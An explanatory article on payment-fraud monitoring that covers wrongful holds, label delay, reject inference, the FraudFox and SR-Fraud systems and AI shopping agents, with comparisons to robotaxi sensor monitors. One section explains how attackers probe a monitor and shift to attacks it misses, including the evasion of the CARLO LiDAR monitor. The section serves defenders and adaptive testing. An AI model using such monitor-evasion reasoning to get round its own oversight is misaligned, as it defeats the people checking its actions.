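Complaints to the UK's Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial companies, give a partial view of how banks treat scam victims. At most companies, complaints equalled about 1% to 2% of scam claims, but at four they equalled 4% to 13%. Frontier Economics interprets these rates as a sign of uneven refund decisions. The rates are little help in measuring wrongful holds, because a customer whose honest payment the bank stopped has no scam claim to make.

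### Who gets stopped more often?

According to Frontier Economics, the extra checks in the UK fall mainly on riskier payments, including cryptocurrency purchases and international payments, and on riskier customers, including suspected mules and potentially vulnerable people. Targeting these groups makes sense because scams are probably more common among them, but honest customers in the same groups also face more interruptions.

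In a hypothetical example, two honest customers each make 252 payments a year. One makes only domestic payments, and the other sends one of them a month to family abroad. If the bank wrongly flags 0.02% of domestic payments and 2% of international ones, and its errors are independent, the first has about a 5% chance of at least one wrongful alarm in a year, and the second has about a 25% chance. The flag rates are invented, and a good monitor would learn to recognise a regular recipient. But migrants are more likely to send money abroad, so they could face more wrongful alarms even if the model had no data on nationality.

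A bank can check whether it wrongly stops some groups more often than others by comparing false positive rates among honest customers in each group. Comparing precision would be misleading, since it also depends on each group's base rate of fraud. Even if false positive rates are equal, the harm may not be, because a delayed transfer is a more serious problem for someone whose rent is due than for someone with savings.

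Deciding whether to intervene is harder with vulnerable customers, who may benefit most from a phone call or a hold but also suffer most from a mistaken one. Banks also disagree about who is vulnerable. Under the refund rule, companies identified between 2% and 38% of claims as coming from vulnerable customers. That range seems too wide to reflect only differences in their customers, so two people in the same situation may get different treatment at different banks.

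### Scams that take an hour and scams that take weeks

The time a bank has to intervene depends on the scam. PYMNTS's *Fraud Trends Put Fragmented Defenses Under Pressure* (2026) reports that 43% of scam victims paid within an hour, while 18% took at least two weeks.

The data appear to come from a survey of 9,524 US consumers in July 2026, reported in PYMNTS's *Fraud's Loyalty Tax* (2026). Of those surveyed, 1,913 said they had personally been the victim of their costliest scam of the past five years. The survey's introduction names no sponsor. If the 43% refers to those 1,913 people, and they were a random sample, the margin of error would be about two percentage points.

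The 43% shouldn't be read as the share of authorised fraud that happens within an hour, because the survey has two problems that matter more than the margin. People may not remember accurately how long a scam from several years ago took. The survey also covers 31 types of scam, and victims most often named identity theft as their costliest, though it may involve no payment by the victim.

Still, the split between fast and slow scams is plausible, and each kind calls for a different response. The bank has little time to notice a fast scam before the payment, but a hold of a day or two may be long enough for the pressure on the victim to wear off. A short hold may achieve little against a belief that formed over weeks in a slow scam, but the bank has plenty of time to detect a pattern.

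UK Finance's figures show how many chances a bank gets:

| Type of scam | Payments per case in 2025 | Average payment |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase | 1.5 | £449 |
| Investment | 3.8 | £3,871 |
| Romance | 9.7 | £637 |

Romance scams often start with small payments that look ordinary. If a bank recognised a typical scam after the third payment, it could still prevent about two thirds of the payments, and probably a larger share of the money. The victim may not alert the bank, because 40% of romance scam victims in the PYMNTS data told nobody, compared with 11% of all victims. Some of these unreported scams will also never appear in the records banks use to train their monitors.

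A customer's preparations for a large payment can reveal a slow scam. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime unit, has found that victims of investment scams empty their savings, sell investments and take on debt before they pay. A bank that watches for this sequence could phone the customer days before the transfer. But people buying a house do much the same things, often in the same order.

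## What happens when attackers adapt to the monitor?

A monitor's true positive rate can fall sharply once attackers know how it works, even if nobody changes the monitor. Suppose developers test a monitor on ten kinds of attack, with 100 attempts of each. It catches every attempt of nine kinds but misses every attempt of the tenth, so its true positive rate is 90%. Once attackers discover that the monitor misses the tenth kind, they will use only that kind, and the true positive rate in service will drop to zero.

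Attackers can learn about a monitor from its responses. A thief sees at once whether a payment went through, and someone who buys the same LiDAR model as a robotaxi company can experiment in private. They can then stay below the threshold or switch to something the monitor doesn't check. Researchers got past the LiDAR monitor CARLO in a similar way, by placing phantom objects farther from the car.

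In an adaptive evaluation, testers try to anticipate how attackers will adapt. They get full knowledge of the monitor, design attacks against it and the main system together, and report the worst result instead of the average. How convincing a good score is depends on the testers' effort, since a better attacker might succeed where they failed.

### Half the distance

There is also a theoretical reason to doubt very good detection results. Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that the two tasks are closely linked. NIST bases its doubts about detection on this result.

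The proof concerns attackers who can change an input only up to a certain distance, for example by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels per pixel in an image. A detector is robust at that distance if it labels the original input correctly and either correctly labels or rejects every altered version within that distance. A classifier can't reject inputs, so to be robust it must label every version correctly.

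Suppose someone has a robust detector for distance 8. Tramèr turns it into a robust classifier for distance 4:

1. Run the detector on the image. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects the image, search all images within distance 4 for one that it accepts, and use that image's label.

The search always succeeds, because the original image is within distance 4 and the detector accepts it. Any image the search finds is at most 4 + 4 = 8 from the original, and within that distance the detector never gives a wrong label, so the classifier's answer is correct.

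The "nearly" in the title refers to the halved distance and the amount of computation needed. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 brightness values, and each can take up to nine values within distance 4, so the number of images to search can have more than 2,900 digits. Conversely, a robust classifier for distance 4 gives a detector for distance 8. This detector rejects any image that has a differently labelled neighbour within distance 4, and searching for such a neighbour can be just as slow.

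A strong detection claim implies a surprising advance in classification, even if the implied classifier would be impossibly slow. Tramèr argues that this is because a shortage of data, not of computing power, seems to hold back robust classifiers. Of the 14 published detectors he examined, 12 implied a classifier far better than any known at the time. One claimed 75% accuracy under attack, while the best classifier managed 30% against input changes half as large.

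Most of these developers had tested their detectors only on fixed attacks, and other researchers later broke many of the detectors. Even an adaptive test can be too weak. In its developers' tests, one detector for handwritten digits missed at most 5% of adaptive attacks. But the tests allowed changes larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker could have turned one digit into another.

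The theorem does not rule out detection, and it doesn't cover every attack. It requires a measure of distance in which a detour is never shorter than the direct route. The usual measure of a patch's size, the number of adjoining pixels it changes, does not meet this condition, so the proof does not extend to stickers on stop signs. The theorem also compares detection and classification on the same evidence. A second sensor that the attacker can't reach could make both much easier. The result is least relevant to payment fraud, where the monitor's main task is already to classify and a thief's payment is not a slightly altered version of an honest one.

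### Fraud that nobody has confirmed yet

Payment companies face adaptive attackers every day and retrain their models to keep up. But the newest fraud is missing from the training data because of label delay, the time between a payment and confirmation of whether it was fraud. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Manapat's 2018 talk about fraud detection at Stripe, gives the example of a model trained on 31 December. The developers used payments from January to September for training and October's for testing. They left out November and December because cardholders might still dispute those payments. On its first day in service, the model therefore had no training data from the previous three months.

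*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) puts the usual delay before labels arrive at 30 to 180 days. During that time the model can become outdated through concept drift, a change in what fraudulent or honest payments look like. *Dataset shift quantification for credit card fraud detection* (2019), a study of Belgian card payments, notes that companies mostly discover drift when their model's error rate rises, which they can measure only once they have labels.

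Some companies therefore watch for changes in the payments or the scores, which doesn't require labels. Solozobov tested four such measures on 1.37 million loans, a related problem with even longer delays. The measures responded when he altered the applicants' data, but they did not change at all when he changed only which applicants defaulted, because a fixed model gives the same scores to the same data. If payments to new recipients stay as common as before but twice as many of them are scams, these measures will not reveal the increase.

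Investigators can provide some labels sooner. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) describes a system that combines two models, one trained on older confirmed cases and one on investigators' recent findings. The second adapts faster, but it learns only from payments that raised an alarm, so it may miss a new kind of fraud that doesn't raise one.

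### What the refused payments would have shown

Waiting longer does not help with refused payments, because nobody can dispute a payment that never happened. In this invented example, a monitor refuses about a quarter of payments from new devices:

| Payments from new devices | Number | Fraudulent | Fraud rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 7,600 | 200 | 2.6% |
| Refused | 2,400 | 1,800 | 75% |
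| All | 10,000 | 2,000 | 20% |

The company sees outcomes only for the payments in the first row. A new model trained on those payments will estimate the fraud risk of new devices at 2.6%, when it is actually 20%. If it replaces the old model, it may approve many of the 1,800 fraudulent payments that the old one blocked.

The random sample that shows how many refusals are correct can also remove this bias. Suppose the company approves a random 5% of the payments it would otherwise refuse, or 120 payments, and about 90 turn out to be fraudulent. Each of the 120 represents 20 payments, so the company counts it 20 times in training. The 90 frauds then count as 1,800, and the estimated fraud rate returns to 20%. At £100 per fraud, the company loses £9,000, but 30 honest customers can make purchases that it would otherwise have refused.

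Manapat reported that when Stripe's team repeated the same training procedure a year later, the new model was much worse. He accepted that fraudsters adapt, but blamed the drop mainly on training data that the previous model had already filtered.

To reduce the cost, Stripe approved more of the payments just above the threshold, where the model was least certain, and very few of those with the highest scores. This makes the estimates less stable. If the company approves only one in 10,000 of the highest-scoring payments, each approved one counts 10,000 times, and a single case can noticeably change the estimated accuracy. Thieves can also try repeatedly, and a thief who gets a fresh 5% chance with each of 20 attempts has a 64% chance of at least one approval. Manapat recommended making one random choice for a whole checkout session, which also keeps the sampled cases more independent.

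eBay's researchers tried to learn from refused payments without approving any. Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, had 2.06 million approved payments with known outcomes and 3.91 million blocked ones without. They used the newest fraud model's score as a substitute for the missing outcome, and a language model wrote the rule for rewarding or penalising each decision during training.

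They tested the resulting system on payments from April to July 2026, at settings that caught 80%, 85% or 90% of the fraud by value. Its precision by value averaged 6.8 percentage points higher than that of eBay's existing model, and 3.4 points higher than that of a similar system trained only on approved payments. But at the 90% setting, the system trained only on approved payments did better in three of the four months.

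The researchers warn that blocked payments are not a random sample and that the substitute scores are not true outcomes. Their test needed confirmed outcomes, so it presumably covered only approved payments and can't show whether the new system judges blocked payments correctly.

### FraudFox: changing the weights

Amazon uses a system that updates more often than a full retraining would allow. Butler, Fan and Faloutsos (2026), in *FraudFox*, start with several existing fraud indicators and combine them into one score. When the company learns whether an order was fraudulent, the system adjusts the weight of each indicator:

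new weights = old weights + a × K × (outcome − predicted risk)

The outcome is 1 for fraud and 0 for an honest order. K is the gain of a Kalman filter, which is also used to estimate a car's position, and is larger when the current weights are more uncertain. The factor a controls how quickly older orders lose influence. When a is 1, the filter works normally. When a is above 2, each new order increases the uncertainty of earlier estimates, so recent orders count for more.

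Butler and colleagues expect fraudsters to probe the system and then place orders that just avoid investigation. They therefore give more weight to orders near the line between approval and investigation:

importance = β × e^(−α × distance from the line)

With α set to 1, an order two units from the line counts about 14% as much as one on it.

The line depends on the order's value v, the cost of an investigation c, the cost of annoying an honest customer f, the profit margin m and the share of the value lost to fraud d. FraudFox investigates when the probability of fraud exceeds:

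(c + f + m × v) / (f + (m + d) × v)

In an invented example, an investigation costs £5, annoying a customer costs £10, the margin is 10% and the loss is 90%. The threshold for investigating is then 57% for a £20 order and 17% for a £200 order. The formula assumes the company earns nothing from an honest order it investigates. If the sale normally goes ahead afterwards, the right threshold for the £200 order is about 8%, so using the formula would lead to too few investigations.

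The number of investigators also changes, so FraudFox calculates many versions of the weights in advance. It records how many investigations each version requires and how much fraud it catches in total, then discards any version if another catches more fraud with fewer investigations. Suppose version A catches £60,000 of fraud with 1,000 investigations, B catches £90,000 with 2,000, and C catches £52,500 with 1,500. FraudFox drops C because A catches more with fewer investigations. It keeps both A and B, so managers can switch from A to B when they have more staff.

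The published evidence for this is thin. FraudFox runs inside a larger live system, and a chart shows lower fraud losses with it than without it. But the chart is smoothed and gives no amounts, and the paper describes no randomised comparison. The other test used artificial data with two indicators, one nearly perfect and one nearly useless, which swapped roles partway through. Fixed weights never recovered from the swap, but FraudFox did, and faster when it forgot old data. This shows that the updating works in a simple case, but not how well FraudFox handles months of label delay or fraudsters who respond to its changes.

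### SR-Fraud: proposals and a separate verifier

Coinbase, the cryptocurrency exchange, has tested a more cautious way to update a monitor. *SR-Fraud* leaves the model that scores payments unchanged and updates only a small set of rules around it. That model, a general-purpose language model, reviews payments after a standard fraud model has screened them. It reads the current payment, up to 15 earlier ones and a summary of recent activity, and gives a risk level from 1 to 5. A payment rated 4 or 5 is blocked.

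Once a week, a second language model analyzes confirmed errors and proposes conditions that might have caught them. An ordinary program combines these into rules and checks them against past outcomes. It admits a new blocking rule only if, on a cautious estimate, the rule's precision is more than 15% higher than the scoring model's, and it admits at most five rules a week. The rules can block a payment at level 3 or release one at level 4, but they can't change clearer decisions. Since blocked payments have no outcomes, the program evaluates possible releases using similar level 3 payments that went through.

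The researchers replayed nine weeks of real payments in order and withheld each week's outcomes for two weeks. The data contained 16,140 payments, including 813 frauds. They had removed many honest payments, so the 5% fraud rate is not Coinbase's real one. The table compares the systems with CatBoost, a decision-tree model, trained once before the test. The first three columns are differences in percentage points:

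| System | Precision | Fraud cases caught | Fraud value caught | Payments blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost, retrained monthly | +4.2 | +4.1 | +3.9 | 5.0% |
| Language model alone | −0.9 | +5.0 | −7.6 | 6.0% |
| Language model with unchecked notes | −13.3 | +23.5 | +26.1 | 14.8% |
| SR-Fraud | +4.5 | +12.3 | +11.7 | 6.1% |

The third row shows why the verifier matters. In that version, a language model wrote notes about its past errors and used them the following week without any check. It caught much more fraud but blocked more than twice as many payments as SR-Fraud.

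SR-Fraud's advantage over the retrained CatBoost model is less certain. SR-Fraud blocked more payments, which makes it easier to catch fraud. When each system blocked 982 payments, SR-Fraud caught 3.7 percentage points more of the fraud cases and its precision was 3.1 points higher, but both differences were small enough to be due to chance.

The language model did much better during a sudden attack in the eighth week, which accounted for 206 of the frauds. When both models blocked the same number of payments, it caught 24 percentage points more of these frauds than the retrained CatBoost model. The weekly updates can't explain this, because the outcomes of that attack arrived after the replay had ended. The language model seems to have detected the attack by comparing payments with recent history.

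The weekly updates contributed little during the test. Compared with a version that kept its initial rules throughout, they raised the share of fraud cases caught by 0.5 percentage points and the share of fraud value caught by 4.3 points. Most of the rules' benefit came from those the system had built from earlier data. The verifier ran 9,789 checks on proposed rules, and only eight rules entered service. With so many checks, some rules could pass by luck, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not formally correct for this.

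The replay also can't show how attackers would respond to SR-Fraud, because the recorded fraudsters were reacting to Coinbase's earlier defences. The data come from one company and include only payments that its earlier screening had allowed. A typical decision took 1.3 seconds, while many card systems allow only 100 to 200 milliseconds, although Coinbase would use SR-Fraud only for selected payments.

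Updating the language model is also risky. In tests, replacing Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the newer Sonnet 5, without the added rules, reduced the share of fraud cases caught by 22 percentage points. A company that changes its scoring model therefore needs to repeat the tests, even if the new model is better at most other tasks.

### When the customer is a piece of software

Honest behaviour changes too. AI agents can search for a product and pay for it on a customer's behalf, and their purchases may be the largest change in years. Visa had nearly 50 AI partners in production in October 2026 and expected that number to double within months, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Credentials Reach 5.2 Billion as Network Expands Into Agentic Commerce* (2026).

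Such a purchase can look like fraud to a monitor trained on human shoppers. The agent may run on a server far from the customer's home, fill in a form instantly and buy something at four in the morning. It leaves no natural typing pattern or mouse movement. Shops have also spent years blocking automated visitors, many of them testing stolen card numbers. If a monitor refuses most agents' payments, no one learns whether those payments were fraudulent, so retraining on approved payments may never correct the mistake. Approving a random sample of the payments it would otherwise refuse would help here too.

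The card networks are trying to make honest AI agents identifiable. *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce* (Adams, 2026) reports that Visa and Mastercard have released products for managing the risks of AI agents and are working with Ant International on a shared "know-your-agent" protocol. The three companies want their separate systems to work together, according to *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (McConvey, 2026). The protocol's name echoes the "know your customer" checks that banks run on account holders.

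These schemes are at an early stage. *Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud* (Daly, 2026) describes pilots by Visa, the business-payment companies BILL and Billtrust, and J.P. Morgan's Kinexys unit. In November, Visa launched a new version of Visa CLI, a wallet for AI agents. *Visa Uses Payment Credentials to Verify AI Agents* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that Visa verifies agents through payment credentials. No public figures seem to exist yet on how much fraud such checks prevent or how many legitimate agents they reject.

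Identifying agents should work best against impostors, such as a criminal's program that pretends to be a customer's shopping agent. It can't establish that the customer wanted a particular purchase. A fake shop might deceive a properly identified agent, and the payment would then pass the identity check. Limiting what an agent may buy would reduce the possible loss. Mastercard's chief digital officer, Pablo Fourez, expects customers to give agents more authority only as they gain confidence from using them, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Bets Shoppers Will Trust AI Agents One Purchase at a Time* (2026). This gradual increase would also give banks time to collect examples of normal agent behaviour before the purchases become large.

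### Daily attacks and staged ones

The shortage of real attacks on cars also affects how quickly each field can adapt. A criminal usually has to repeat a payment fraud method to make much money from it, and each use gives the fraud team more evidence. Someone could develop an attack on a robotaxi in private, and developers might not see it until it is first used on a public road.

Vehicle teams do have the advantage that they can often check a false alarm quickly, whereas a bank may never learn whether a payment it refused was honest. If a monitor flags a real parked van as a phantom, the car will usually have better evidence a few seconds later, as it gets closer and other sensors detect the van. Developers can also run a new monitor on ordinary trips without letting it control the car and count how often it would have intervened. This measures false alarms at little risk, but it can't measure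 what share of attacks the monitor catches if nobody attacks the cars.

Car companies need staged attacks to test how their monitors handle attackers who adapt, because they can't safely ignore a random sample of possible pedestrians on public roads, the way a bank can let through a random sample of suspicious payments and measure the losses. Preferably, the testers know the monitor but did not build it. These tests are slow and expensive, and safety limits what the testers can try.

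Fixing a weakness also takes longer when it lies in the hardware. A robotaxi company can update its software remotely, much as Stripe can launch a new fraud model within an hour. But new software can't add a second antenna to a satellite receiver, or make a LiDAR check the pattern of returning pulses if its electronics don't support this. The company would have to replace the part in every vehicle, and an attacker who had found the weakness could keep using it until then.
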